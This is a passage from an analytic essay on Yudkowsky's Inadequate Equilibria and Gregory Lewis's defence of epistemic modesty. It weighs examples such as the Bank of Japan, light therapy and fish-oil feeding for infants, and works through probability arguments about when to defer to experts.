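People who want the neglected good for themselves are in a better position. A patient doesn't need a grant or a publication to benefit from a treatment that researchers have overlooked.

### Three causes of inadequacy

Yudkowsky traced inadequacy to three causes. One is that the people who make a decision may gain little from making it well. His example was infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. By his figures, these infections killed 60,000 Americans a year. A five-item checklist, which included hand-washing, cut infections by at least half, but hospitals were slow to adopt it. Infections eventually fell by 43% nationwide, which Carl Shulman thought was probably due in part to a new law that tied hospitals' federal payments to reducing them.

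Another cause is asymmetric information, in which some people know things that the decision-makers cannot find out or have no reason to trust. Suppose sound used cars are worth $10,000 and defective ones $4,000, and a third of the cars for sale are defective. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $8,000, the average value. Some owners of sound cars will then refuse to sell, so the share of defective cars rises and the price falls further. Yudkowsky thinks something similar happens with public warnings. People hear so many false or exaggerated alarms that someone who has found a real danger can't easily get their attention.

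The remaining cause is a bad equilibrium that nobody can leave alone. Suppose scientists in some field could switch from a famous old journal to a new one with better standards. A scientist decides where to publish, and a university hiring committee decides which journal to reward. In this illustrative table, the scientist's payoff comes first and the committee's second:

| | Committee rewards old journal | Committee rewards new journal |
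|---|---|---|
| Scientist publishes in old journal | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Scientist publishes in new journal | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both favour the old journal, each gets 2. A scientist who switches alone gets 0, because the committee won't hire her. A committee that switches alone also gets 0, because the best scientists still publish in the old journal. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

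Both would get 3 if they switched together, and then neither would want to switch back. But if the committee will switch with probability p, the scientist should expect 3p from switching and 2(1 − p) from staying, so switching is better for her only if p is above 40%. The committee faces the same calculation about her, and in a real field thousands of people would have to expect each other to switch. Fields have occasionally done this, when a journal's entire editorial board resigned and started a new journal that the rest of the field then used.

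A single altruist can sometimes repair a system with one broken part. If funders want to save lives and only the researchers are chasing citations, one researcher who doesn't mind a weaker publication record can take on the best neglected project. But if the funders are chasing prestige as well, she won't get funding. Yudkowsky therefore expected the worst failures to persist even when many people inside the system can see them.

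Yudkowsky admitted that he was forcing a long list of problems into three categories. He even counted cognitive bias as asymmetric information, reasoning that if you can see someone's bias but can't get them to trust you about it, you have information they lack. The categories are so broad that almost any institution, including one that works well, will fit at least one of them.

### The Bank of Japan

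Yudkowsky's main example began with a footnote in a draft paper, where he dismissed Japan's monetary policy as deranged because its central bank was creating too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this, since Japan also had an ageing population, few women in work and a lot of regulation, any of which might explain its slow growth. John had a good record of spotting Yudkowsky's mistakes.

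In *Inadequate Equilibria* Yudkowsky answered that he had no strong reason to presume the bank was right. Only its governing board controlled the money supply, and the board's members earned no bonus if the economy grew. Investors who saw a mistake could not correct it, and they could not make money from it because share prices already reflected it. So he would not have been surprised to find the bank competent or incompetent. He concluded that the bank was wrong because he had read economists, including Sumner, who had made correct predictions before and whose reasoning he could follow.

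In April 2013 the bank changed course under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and pressure from the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe. It set out to double the money supply by buying huge numbers of bonds. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real GDP (its total output, adjusted for inflation) immediately grew by 2.3%, where the previous trend had been downward. He concluded that a lack of money had kept the economy far below its capacity, costing trillions of dollars.

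The growth figure is roughly right, but the claim of an earlier decline is wrong. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, found from official data that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. Growth in the national accounts was 4.2% in 2010, −0.1% in 2011, 1.5% in 2012, 2.0% in 2013 and 0.4% in 2014. It averaged about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2017, compared with 1.7% from 2003 to 2007.

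Japan did have a short downturn just before the change in policy. The Cabinet Office provisionally dated the peak of the business cycle to April 2012, and Kumagai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Has a Proper Environment Come Together for Raising the Consumption Tax?*, put the bottom in November 2012. But the economy still grew by 0.7% in the fiscal year that contained this downturn, compared with 0.3% the year before, according to government statisticians in ESRI's *Annual revision of GDP for FY2012* (2013).

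The recovery therefore started about five months before Kuroda's easing. Yudkowsky's defenders could say that people expected the easing, since Abe had campaigned on monetary policy. The research firm MURC (2013) found that the yen had weakened and share prices had risen since mid-November 2012, and that the resulting optimism boosted growth in early 2013. But other factors also affected growth. MURC (2014) forecast growth of 2.2% for the fiscal year ending in March 2014, and expected a surge in spending just before a rise in the consumption tax.

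The cost of the old policy is harder to estimate. In its own review, the bank estimated that the easing had raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8%, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024). Japan's output is very roughly $5 trillion a year, so this is $65 billion to $90 billion a year. At that rate, the gains would take more than a decade to reach $1 trillion. The bank was assessing its own policy, and economists thought it had not properly examined the side effects, according to Arab News' *Economists see BOJ’s policy review as insufficient* (2024).

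A bolder policy might have achieved more. The bank's goal was 2% inflation, and Kihara and Yamazaki (2024) reported in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* that the bank had concluded the easing was not effective enough to anchor inflation there. The economist Ben Bernanke had criticized the bank long before Yudkowsky did. *A revision to market monetarism* quotes a passage in which Bernanke cited a forecast that Japan's output in late 1999 would be 4.6% below its potential. A gap of that size would cost over $200 billion a year, and could cost trillions if it lasted long enough. But the 4.6% figure was a forecast for a single quarter, and more money might not have closed the whole gap.

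Sumner replied to Barnett that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive, but that the new policy had probably helped. Share prices had reacted as if it would help, and unemployment had fallen below its level in the boom of the mid-2000s. He added that Japan's working-age population was growing much more slowly than before, so steady growth in output might hide an improvement. On this evidence, Yudkowsky was probably right that Japan needed more money, but wrong that its growth figures had dramatically confirmed this.

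Another commenter noticed that Yudkowsky had used the wrong test for the theory he was defending. Sumner wanted central banks to aim for steady growth in total spending, not adjusted for inflation, so the natural first test of the new policy was whether that spending rose. A layperson can therefore choose a good expert and still misunderstand what the expert is claiming.

### The ageing population, low unemployment and deference

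When Yudkowsky posted the chapter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter doubted that Japan was such a clear case of expert failure. From 1992 to 2007, Japan's output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year, not far behind 2.0% in the United States. Its unemployment rate had never gone above 5.6%. The commenter also thought central banks might reasonably be cautious about experiments, because bad monetary policy has done great damage in the past.

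Economic growth looks very different when measured per worker, and it also depends on the starting year. A participant in the exchange *Provocative article on Japan as an economic model* (2013) pointed out that from 2001 to 2011 Japan's economy grew by 0.78% a year and the American one by 1.8%. But Japan's labour force shrank by 5.5% over that period while the American one grew by 9.2%, so output per worker grew by about 1.4% a year in Japan and 0.9% in the United States. Another participant objected that Japan had been at a low point in 2001, and that much of this growth was therefore only recovery.

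The ageing population explains some of Japan's slow growth, as John had suggested, but it doesn't show that the bank's policy was right, because a country can have too few workers and too little money at the same time. Low unemployment is a better objection to Yudkowsky's claim that the economy was far below capacity, because such an economy usually has many people looking for work. The later fall in unemployment suggests that Japan had some unused capacity, though perhaps not as much as Yudkowsky thought.

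Gregory Lewis made a different objection in the same discussion. He said that he would probably have agreed with Yudkowsky about the bank even if he hadn't known or understood the economic argument, because Yudkowsky had given reasons to doubt the bank's authority and economists with good track records disagreed with it. Siding with those economists was a form of deference, so the example could not show that deference fails. Lewis wanted a case in which Yudkowsky had relied on his own knowledge of economics, without expert support, and had been right. Without such experts to consult, Lewis would have expected the bank's imperfect incentives to be a better guide to the truth than an amateur's argument.

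This objection largely succeeds. Yudkowsky emphasized that he had not worked out the correct policy. He compared choosing between experts to picking which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning the race yourself. That is a good reason to think laypeople can sometimes tell when an institution is wrong. But someone who carefully defers to experts can also choose between them this way, and may disagree with Yudkowsky only about how much a layperson's own grasp of the arguments should count.

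### A hundred and thirty light bulbs

Yudkowsky deferred less in his second example. His wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. Doctors usually treat it with a lightbox, a bright lamp that patients sit in front of for about half an hour a day. The lightbox had not worked for her, but spending part of the winter in Chile had. Yudkowsky reasoned that if sunlight worked and a small lamp didn't, she might need more light. He put up 65 bright LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom, for about $600.

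He first searched online for anyone who had tried this and found nothing. A sceptic could have taken this as evidence against the idea, because stringing up bulbs might, by Yudkowsky's estimate, help about 3% of Americans if it worked, and a company could presumably make money by selling suitable lights. But he did not think medical researchers were competing to find new treatments the way investors compete to find cheap shares. Later he bought a used book on the disorder for $6 and found no such experiment in it either. He still would not have bet at odds far from even on whether anyone had published one.

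According to a footnote in *Inadequate Equilibria*, the lights mostly cured Brienne's symptoms in the winter of 2015. The following winter she usually had fewer bulbs around her, and the improvement was only partial. She no longer had the suicidal thoughts of earlier years. The difference between the two winters weakly suggests that the amount of light mattered, but this is one person's experience, and depression often varies from year to year for other reasons. Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably, though he thought it was worth trying for other people whom lightboxes hadn't helped.

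In 2022 Julia Sandkühler and colleagues reported a randomized trial of a similar idea in 62 patients. For four weeks, some spent at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home, and the others spent 30 minutes a day in front of a standard lightbox. Both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the light. It also didn't test Yudkowsky's main hope, that much brighter rooms would help people who had not responded to a lightbox.

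The trial fits his theory of institutions better than his theory of the disorder. Researchers do seem to have left a fairly obvious idea untested for a long time, but when they tested it, it worked about as well as the existing treatment.

His decision to try the lights was sensible in any case. Even if he had given them only a 10% chance of working, spending $600 would have been worthwhile if the couple valued a cure at more than $6,000. The bulbs were unlikely to do much harm, and the couple would learn the result within one winter. A person in this position doesn't need to know whether medical research is adequate, or to believe that they know better than doctors. A dissenting view is much harder to justify this way when trying it out is expensive or dangerous.

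### Fish oil for newborn babies

The gravest example in the book concerns babies who cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. For decades, American hospitals gave them a mixture in which all the fat came from soybean oil, and many developed serious liver disease. Yudkowsky cited a popular health book by Jaminet and Jaminet, which put the death rate on soybean oil at 30% by age four and described a study of babies who already had liver damage. Of 42 whom doctors switched to fish oil, three died and one needed a liver transplant (about 10% in total). Of 49 on soybean oil, twelve died and six needed a transplant (about 37%).

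In 2012 only Boston Children's Hospital could provide the fish-oil mixture in the United States, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines. By 2016 doctors could apply for emergency permission to use Omegaven, a fish-oil product approved in Europe, for a baby whose liver was already damaged.

Yudkowsky thought all three causes of inadequacy were at work. Researchers would gain little from running a large study to confirm a known result, and doctors could lose their jobs for using an unapproved product without permission. Few people understood enough about fats to know that the warning was serious. Hospitals, journals or politicians that tried to act differently on their own would mostly harm themselves.

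The US Food and Drug Administration approved Omegaven for children with this liver disease in July 2018, the year after the book appeared. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that sick babies had been going without a useful treatment. But the studies behind the approval, like his example of 42 and 49 babies, compared treated babies with earlier patients, not with a randomly assigned group. Improvements in other care could therefore explain part of the difference, as could the larger doses of fat that many of the earlier patients had received.

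The dose may matter a good deal. In 2014 Deepika Nehra and colleagues reported a trial in which they randomly gave newborns fish oil or soybean oil at the same low dose. They stopped after 19 babies because so few in either group were developing the disease. Nineteen babies are too few to show that the oils are equally safe, but the result suggests that doctors could prevent some of the harm by giving less soybean oil.

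According to Omegaven's approved label, it also hasn't been shown to prevent the disease, nor have its benefits been shown to come from its balance of omega-6 and omega-3 fats. Yudkowsky had blamed the harm mainly on the balance of these fats. He was probably right about the treatment for babies who were already ill, but more confident about the cause than the evidence allowed. He was also siding with specialists again, since doctors at a leading children's hospital had developed the treatment and spent years arguing for it.

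### Finding inadequacy everywhere

Yudkowsky warned readers that his theory was easy to misuse. If they applied it carelessly, he wrote, "you will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it". For example, someone might wrongly explain the babies' deaths by saying that parents don't really care about newborns. If that were true, few parents would have gone to great lengths to save them, yet some drove for hours every month to collect the fish-oil mixture from Boston.

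He had made mistakes of this kind himself. Physicists searching for the Higgs boson, a particle their theories predicted, had ruled out 90% of its possible mass range. Yudkowsky then bet $25 at even odds that they would never find it, partly because he had read harsh criticism of modern theoretical physics. If all the masses were equally likely, the bet made sense only for someone whose odds before the search were below about ten to one in favor of the particle existing. The physicists found it in the remaining range, and he concluded that he had underrated them.

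He had also trusted doctors both too little and too much. When a girlfriend had a headache and saw lopsided blobs of colour, he feared a stroke and was alarmed that the emergency room staff seemed so calm, but she was having her first migraine. When a dermatologist's treatment for his dandruff didn't work, he did nothing more for eight years. Then he read that a fungus often causes dandruff, and largely cured his own with an imported shampoo. A commenter defended the dermatologist, pointing out that doctors often treat the most likely cause first and expect patients to come back if that fails. By the time Yudkowsky did his own research, he knew that the first treatment had failed, which the dermatologist had not known.

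Because the three causes are so common, finding one in an institution is weak evidence that it is failing. Suppose 30% of institutions are failing at some task, and an analyst can find at least one cause in 95% of those and 80% of the rest. Finding one then raises the chance of failure only from 30% to 34%. Yudkowsky's remedy was to test these judgements as often as possible by making bets and running cheap experiments.

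He also thought that opportunities to do better than the experts were rare, even in a badly organized world. He estimated that most people who spent years trying would substantially improve on existing knowledge at most twice in their lives. About once a year, they might combine other people's neglected ideas into something that worked better for them personally. They could pick the right side in an existing dispute between experts much more often.

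Even strong evidence that an institution is failing does not show that a particular critic is right. Suppose you are normally 90% confident that a central bank's policy is about right, and learning about its governors' incentives lowers this to 70%. The chance that the policy is wrong has tripled, to 30%. But the bank could be creating too little money, creating too much, or making some other mistake. If these three errors seem equally likely, the chance that it is creating too little is only 10%. To raise that to 50%, you would need evidence that is nine times as likely if the bank is creating too little money as if it is not, which the governors' incentives do not provide.

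## Gregory Lewis's case for strong modesty, 2017

Gregory Lewis built much of his case for deference on the possibility that a flawed institution may still judge a question better than its critics do. His *In defence of epistemic modesty* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October 2017, while the first chapters of *Inadequate Equilibria* were coming out online. Like Yudkowsky, Lewis starts with the stock market. He imagines a mother who plans to make easy money by betting that Google's share price will fall. Her child could argue with her about what Google is worth, or could point out that she will be betting against professionals with more data, that most day traders make very little, and that the whole family thinks it's a bad idea. These last three points concern how often people in her position turn out to be right, rather than Google itself.

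Lewis calls this kind of reasoning epistemic modesty, and he separates modesty in theory from modesty in practice. Modesty in theory is the view that facts about who believes what ought to affect your credence, and modesty in practice is the view that you should actually use those facts when you make up your mind. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, for instance because they believe people are so bad at identifying experts that thinking for themselves works better.

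Nearly everyone accepts some epistemic modesty. If you leave for work on Tuesday and all your neighbours have put their bins out, for example, you should doubt your belief that the collection is on Thursday. Lewis argued for a much stronger form: in virtually all cases, the credences of your epistemic peers and superiors should dominate your own, and your conviction should count for no more than any single peer's.

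Lewis's rule of thumb is to find the group of experts best placed to answer the question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. Beckstead had allowed people to depart from elite opinion when their reasons would persuade the elite. Lewis allows this too, but only as a forecast of what the experts will think once they hear the reasons, and he expects most such forecasts to be too optimistic.

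Lewis exempts questions that have no experts, such as the colour of his desk, and questions on which you are the expert, such as which music helps you work. He thought he might be the world's leading authority on how much ill health a doctor prevents over a career, because hardly anyone else had looked into it. Even on that question, he imagined many equally reasonable people studying it, doubted that they would all accept his methods, and lowered his confidence.

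### Adam, Beatrice and the oak tree

Lewis argues mainly from symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are perfect epistemic peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They discuss it until each knows all the other's reasons, but Adam's credence that it is an oak is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about the tree, but he knows their credences and knows that they are peers. He has no reason to favour either, so he settles on 0.6. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are peers, and the right credence can't depend on which of them a person happens to be, so Lewis thinks they should settle on 0.6 too.

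Suppose the evidence supports Adam's figure in half of such disputes and Beatrice's in the other half. Missing the supported figure worsens Adam's expected Brier score by the square of the gap. If he always keeps his own figure, his expected loss is 0 half the time and 0.4² = 0.16 the other half, an average of 0.08. If he moves to the middle, it is 0.2² = 0.04 every time. The same figures apply to Beatrice.

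*Epistemic modesty*, a November 2017 blog post whose author had not yet seen Lewis's essay, makes the same argument about two people who assign a claim probabilities of 80% and 20%. The argument is hard to fault when the two are peers. It does not support the deal Yudkowsky had imagined with a creationist, in which both would settle on 50%, because the creationist is not a peer on biology and nearly all biologists side with Yudkowsky.

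Lewis's case for the midpoint is weaker than his case for symmetry. He says Adam and Beatrice should meet in the middle even if they have heard only each other's credences and not the reasons, but they may then have different evidence. Suppose both started at even odds and then saw unrelated clues. Adam's clue favours an oak by 4 to 1, and Beatrice's counts against it by 3 to 2. Together the clues favour an oak by 8 to 3, or 73%, while the midpoint of their credences is 60%. Lewis admits in a footnote that plain averaging isn't exactly right, and mentions Finney's two coins, but he expects a better formula to give much the same results. That is plausible when people have shared their evidence and differ only over its weight, but it can be badly wrong when they haven't shared it.

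Lewis argues that Adam shouldn't take the average and then adjust it for his own reasons, even though he knows them better than anyone, because he would be counting them twice. Adam already used everything he noticed about the leaves to reach 0.8. If he averages that with Beatrice's 0.4 to get 0.6, and then averages 0.6 with his own 0.8, he ends up at 0.7, which gives his view three times the weight of hers.

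This reply works only if the reasons reveal nothing new about the people who give them. A commenter on the essay imagined asking Adam and Beatrice for theirs. Beatrice might say she is a tree expert but left her glasses at home, and Adam might say he calls every fifth tree an oak. Lewis agreed that Oliver could investigate like this, but said Oliver would then have a view of his own and should give it no more weight than theirs. That seems too strict here, because anyone who hears Adam's explanation learns that he was never a peer.

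### A hundred judges with the same blind spots

The case for averaging seems to get stronger with more than two people. Lewis compares brains to cheap thermometers, which give better results if you take several readings. When people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average is usually closer to the true number than almost all the individual guesses. If each guess has a typical error of s, and the errors are independent, the average of n guesses has a typical error of s/√n. Averaging ten guesses cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

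Experts' errors are rarely independent, because experts read the same textbooks and trust the same data. If n judges each have a typical error of s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the variance of their average (the square of its typical error) is s²(1/n + r(1 − 1/n)). When r is 0, this is Lewis's result. When r is 0.25 and there are a hundred judges, the part in brackets is 0.01 + 0.2475 = 0.2575, and its square root is about 0.51. The crowd's typical error is therefore about half that of a single judge, whereas with independent errors it would be a tenth. A million judges would do hardly any better, and a hundred are only about as accurate as four independent ones.

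This weakens Lewis's argument considerably, because a consensus of thousands may deserve little more trust than a consensus of a dozen. But it does not strengthen the case for a lone dissenter who is no more accurate than the others. Her typical error is still s, about twice the crowd's, and if she learned the subject from the same textbooks, she probably shares the crowd's mistakes.

A dissenter whose errors are independent of the crowd's is in a better position. Suppose she is as accurate as one typical expert. An outsider would minimize error by weighting her view and the crowd's average in inverse proportion to their variances, which gives her about 20% and the hundred experts about 80% between them. She counts for about 26 times as much as any one of them. So the claim that your view should never outweigh one other peer's is too simple when the peers share blind spots. She still gets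 this weight because she is independent, not because the view is her own, and she should mostly believe the crowd. Lewis himself discounts opinions that people have copied from each other.

Deference can create this kind of dependence. Suppose Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 out of respect for Adam, who stays at 0.8. Charlie, whose own look at the tree suggests 0.4, then averages his figure with theirs and gets 0.6. The three original judgements average only 0.53, so he has given Adam too much weight. Lewis's remedy uses the distinction Finney had discussed in 2008. People should tell others their impressions, so that these can be averaged, but act on their all-things-considered beliefs. Zabel (2017), in *Comment on 'In defence of epistemic modesty'*, thought this point deserved more emphasis because she rarely saw anyone outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities make the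 distinction.

Lewis uses the same distinction to answer the worry that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred. Researchers can work on an idea they think is probably wrong. He quotes Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theory of money as a "worker ant" for his profession but says a dictator should carry out the consensus policy.

Most of Lewis's practical advice is about people who know more than you. He compares an amateur's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds almost nothing. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how much more accurate the expert is. If your errors are independent, your own view deserves about 1% of the weight when the expert's typical error is a tenth of yours, and 20% when it is half of yours. Someone who disagrees with physicists about physics is probably close to the first case, but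 in a field where experts do only slightly better than educated outsiders, an outsider's own view still deserves some weight.

Lewis sums up these arguments with a story he calls the epistemic fall. A population of perfect reasoners all hold the same correct credence. Overnight they lose some of their information and reasoning ability and pick up biases. They wake up disagreeing, and nobody remembers the original credence. If they are all about equally impaired, their best guess is the middle of the range. If those who kept more of their ability tend to have higher credences, the original credence was probably higher still. If one group has an obvious bias, the others can correct for it. If the credences of the most able people vary the most, everyone should be very unsure.

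The story shows that Lewis wants something more sophisticated than a vote, since the best estimate may lie outside the range of current opinions. But in the story, opinions start at the truth and then drift away from it in different directions, whereas real opinions may have started from a shared mistake. Experts on a question could all have learned the same wrong answer from their teachers before anyone had good evidence, and studying how their opinions are scattered would then not recover the right one.

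### "How are you better?"

People who disagree with experts usually have an explanation for why the experts are wrong. Lewis thinks they should also have to answer "How are you better?" A bad record of predictions makes economists less credible, but it doesn't make an amateur more reliable than them unless the amateur has a better record. Political bias may distort economics, but amateurs have political biases too, and they know less economics. Pressure to publish may distort only the professionals' views, yet leave them more reliable overall than an intelligent, well-read layperson. And if professional philosophers are hopeless on consciousness, clever people outside universities who think about it may also disagree with the dissenter.

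Lewis was especially suspicious of explanations that leave the dissenter with no peers, noting that most cranks can explain why the mainstream ignores them.

Lewis has a good reply to careless uses of Yudkowsky's theory of institutions. He accepts that incentives can go wrong, but thinks they seldom make experts worse than chance. A drug company wants evidence that its product works whether or not it does, but such evidence is easier to get if the drug works. He also accepts that expertise has gaps. Public health specialists know a lot about smoking and often much less about nicotine. Even so, a few scattered researchers probably do know about nicotine, and an amateur could take a long time to catch up with them.

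Lewis treats arguments that seem decisive in a similar way. A student learns in an introductory course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, because firms will dismiss workers who produce less than it costs to employ them. But in a poll Lewis cites, 38 American economists were fairly evenly split on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers, and they leaned in favour of the policy overall. They all know the introductory argument, so they presumably know something the student doesn't.

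Lewis suggests that a dissenter who has an argument the experts may not have heard should show it to them. If they change their minds, the dissenter was right about its strength, and if they don't, the dissenter should think less of it. Lewis passes on an idea from Pablo Stafforini, another effective altruist, for making the test affordable. The dissenter and a sceptic hire an expert to read the dissenter's work, and whoever wrongly predicted the expert's reaction pays the fee. This is one of the most useful suggestions in the essay, but a field with a shared blind spot may reject a good argument as quickly as a bad one.

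Zabel answered Lewis's question directly. She thought that correcting for common biases was rare but not especially hard, so in certain cases a less-informed person could often beat the expert consensus, at least until more experts learned to do it. Such an advantage should produce a record of successes, but Lewis didn't see one. He compared people with a reputation for being right against the experts to venture capitalists, because their bold guesses came true more often than chance would predict but still mostly failed.

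Suppose ordinary dissenters are right 2% of the time and an unusually good one is right 20% of the time. When the good one disputes a consensus, your confidence in it should fall from 98% to 80%. That is a large drop, but both you and the dissenter should still expect the consensus to be right. Finding out could still be worth years of work if success would be worth more than five times the effort.

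Lewis supported the comparison with his own impressions rather than a count. He also cited the philosopher William MacAskill's warning that some successful contrarians are merely lucky. If a thousand people each make five bold guesses with a 10% chance of being right, about 80 of them will get at least two right by luck. In the comments, a defender said that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very good record, and Lewis granted them one big win, on AI, and little else. Neither side listed all the predictions, including the failures, so the exchange could not settle the matter.

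In an interview in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Lewis complained that effective altruists with no background in public health were confidently recommending policies without reading the research. He thought cloth masks might even increase people's risk, and mentioned a trial in which health workers given cloth masks had done worse than the control group, many of whom wore medical masks. Years later he recalled that public health experts had also made serious mistakes, and guessed that rationalists and effective altruists had on the whole corrected their errors about how the virus spread sooner than most of the profession. He still stood by his essay, but admitted that the pandemic looked at first sight like good material for an argument against it.

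### Modesty about modesty

Lewis believed that most epistemologists, and most of his cleverer friends, rejected strong modesty, so by his own rule he apparently should have rejected it too. He offered several replies, which he called incomplete. Philosophers who defend holding firm in a disagreement may mean that it is permissible, not that it makes a person more accurate. Other theories also run into trouble when people apply them to themselves, including Bayesian reasoning when someone asks what credence to give it. The objection also shows at most that nobody should believe in modesty, not that modesty is false.

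In the end, Lewis exempts modesty from its own rule. Hanson had defended the same exemption for Finney in 2007, and Yudkowsky had rejected it. Lewis at least treats the exemption as a weakness in his position. But it means he can't easily object when a critic proposes another exception on equally good grounds. He concedes that a proper solution might favour some weaker form of modesty.

*Epistemic modesty* raises a related difficulty. Suppose you reason by some method, then lower your confidence slightly because the method might be flawed. The corrected method might be flawed too, so you correct again. If every correction moves you a tenth of the way toward 50%, a credence of 90% becomes 86%, then about 82%, and so on toward 50%. You could stay fairly confident if the corrections shrank fast enough. If they take off 4 points, then 2, then 1 and so on, you never drop below 82%. According to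 the post, it is doubtful that this can work, because meeting one confident peer may require you to drop all the way to 50%. But meeting a peer gives you new evidence, whereas the repeated corrections come from reconsidering the same doubt. You can therefore make a large correction for the disagreement and still have good reason to let the later ones shrink.

Another objection, which Lewis credits to the engineer Eric Drexler, is that nobody can start from a pure outside view. Before you can defer to anyone, you need some idea of what makes a person reliable and which experts deal with which subjects. Lewis compares this to scientific instruments. People had to trust their eyes to build telescopes, but they now learn far more about the stars from telescopes than from looking up, and can use instruments to discover where their eyes mislead them. Similarly, a person can begin with crude ideas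 about who is reliable and later revise them on expert advice. The comparison works well as long as the crude ideas are good enough to pick out reasonable experts, because someone who starts by trusting astrologers may never get the advice needed to correct that mistake.

### Choosing the experts

The hardest cases for Lewis are those where groups of experts disagree. Suppose someone in the early 1940s wanted to know whether explosives thousands of times more powerful than existing ones would soon be developed. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Lewis suggests asking whether the question is really about explosives or about physics, whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, and what a third party with access to both decided. In this case, the third parties were the American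 and German governments, which acted as if the physicists might be right.

These are sensible questions, but a layperson at the time could hardly have answered them. One commenter pointed out that a layperson who tried to find out what the physicists thought might have been shot. The commenter added that anybody who knew a little physics could have seen that a large atomic nucleus might in principle fly apart, because its positive charges repel each other. In this case, looking at the basics of the subject was more useful than searching for the right authority.

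Lewis acknowledges that choosing between groups of experts starts to look like the private judgement he wanted to avoid, and that it leaves a lot of room to fudge the answer. He considers a compromise in which people decide for themselves which smaller questions matter, then defer to the experts on each one. For example, some astronomers dismissed space travel, although they agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration it would need. The two groups disagreed about whether a rocket could produce that acceleration, and astronomers were not experts on rockets.

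Carl Shulman pressed Lewis to say what credences his method gave in difficult cases, suspecting that they would be absurd or that Lewis would quietly abandon the method to avoid absurdity. Lewis published five: 0.1 for the existence of God, 0.1 for libertarian free will (the view that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism), 0.005 for the resurrection of Jesus, one in 100,000 for there ever having been a case of cold fusion, and one in a million for extrasensory perception.

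Lewis's reasoning about God shows how much he had to decide for himself. He largely discounted the fact that most people believe in God, because they did not reach their beliefs independently. He also discounted the belief of most specialists in the philosophy of religion, because believers are more likely to choose that subject. He gave more weight to the tendency of better-informed and more intelligent people to be atheists, but kept his probability that God exists well above zero because some extremely capable people are religious.

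Each of these steps is reasonable, but other reasonable steps could lead to a different conclusion. Suppose 80% of the public, 15% of philosophers and 70% of philosophers of religion believe in God (these figures are invented). Weighting the groups at 5%, 90% and 5% gives a credence of 21%, while weighting them at 20%, 30% and 50% gives about 56%. The result depends largely on the weights, which no group of experts supplied.

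Cold fusion is a better case for Lewis, because the scientists who know most about it overwhelmingly reject it, and the few who disagree have a poor reputation. Hardly any choice of experts would change the verdict. But the consensus doesn't give a probability, and Lewis supplied the figure of one in 100,000 himself.

Lewis does rely on private judgement, as Shulman suspected, but this doesn't refute his case. He can say that judging groups of people is usually easier than judging their arguments, and yields more accuracy per hour of work. That is plausible for climate science or vaccines, where the experts are easy to find and mostly agree, but much less so for religion or the 1940s explosives, where finding the right experts takes nearly as much understanding as answering the question. Shulman wrote in the discussion that you often have to look into the arguments to learn who counts as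 a peer.

A commenter had read the philosophers who defend supervaluationism, a theory about vague words such as "heap", and thought he could explain where they went wrong, so he proposed to stop counting them as peers on that subject. Lewis told him to lower his confidence in his own reasons instead. He argued that people who stop counting others as peers whenever they disagree can never discover that they are wrong. By the same reasoning, an amateur who rejects a basic theorem about infinite sets could conclude that mathematicians are fools.

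A few years later, another essay on the same forum defended the commenter's position. In its example, you regard Geoff and Hilda as equally good judges of whether sleeping pills work. If you already knew that Geoff believed in homeopathy, Lewis would let you trust him less about medicine. But if Geoff first reveals this belief while arguing about sleeping pills, then on a strict reading of Lewis's view, you may not count it against him. The essay finds no good reason for the difference, and this seems right. It also argues that trusting Geoff less isn't egotistical, because your reason is that homeopathy is unscientific, not that you happen to think so.

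That last distinction is sound but doesn't help much in practice, since people who are wrong about homeopathy would describe their reasons in the same way. Geoff is also an easy case, because a modest person could demote him by deferring to doctors about homeopathy. No such consensus supports the essay's more ambitious conclusions, such as the claim that almost everyone should ignore the studies linking diet to disease.

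How much someone's arguments should affect your trust in them depends on how well you can tell good arguments from bad. Suppose 80% of the experts on a subject are reliable. Anna, a skilled critic, finds a serious flaw in the reasoning of 5% of reliable experts and 50% of unreliable ones. When she finds one, the chance that the expert is reliable falls from 80% to 29%, and she is right to stop deferring to that expert. Ben is easily misled, and thinks he has found a serious flaw in the reasoning of 40% of reliable experts and 50% of unreliable ones. When he thinks he has found one, the chance falls only to 76%, and he should go on deferring. Both may feel equally sure that they have found a real flaw. They could test their judgment by assessing arguments on questions that have since been settled.

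## Yudkowsky's case against modest epistemology, and the reviewers, 2017

Lewis wanted people to give their own convictions no more weight than those of an equally good judge. In the later chapters of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky attacked a wider family of views, which hold that people should distrust their own reasoning when it leads them away from the majority or the experts. He was mostly answering people he had talked to. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, a reader who had encouraged him to post it worried that others would think the book was only about Lewis's strong version of modesty.

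Yudkowsky began by asking how he would design a brain that he knew would make mistakes. He would have it spend most of its time on the problem itself, such as Japan's interest rates, and less on how reliable it and other people are. It would predict how accurate each person it dealt with would be, record how they did, and correct the prediction. On this account, people need no special rule for disagreement. They should defer to someone when they have evidence that the person judges better, just as they would accept any other fact about the world.

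### Rule M

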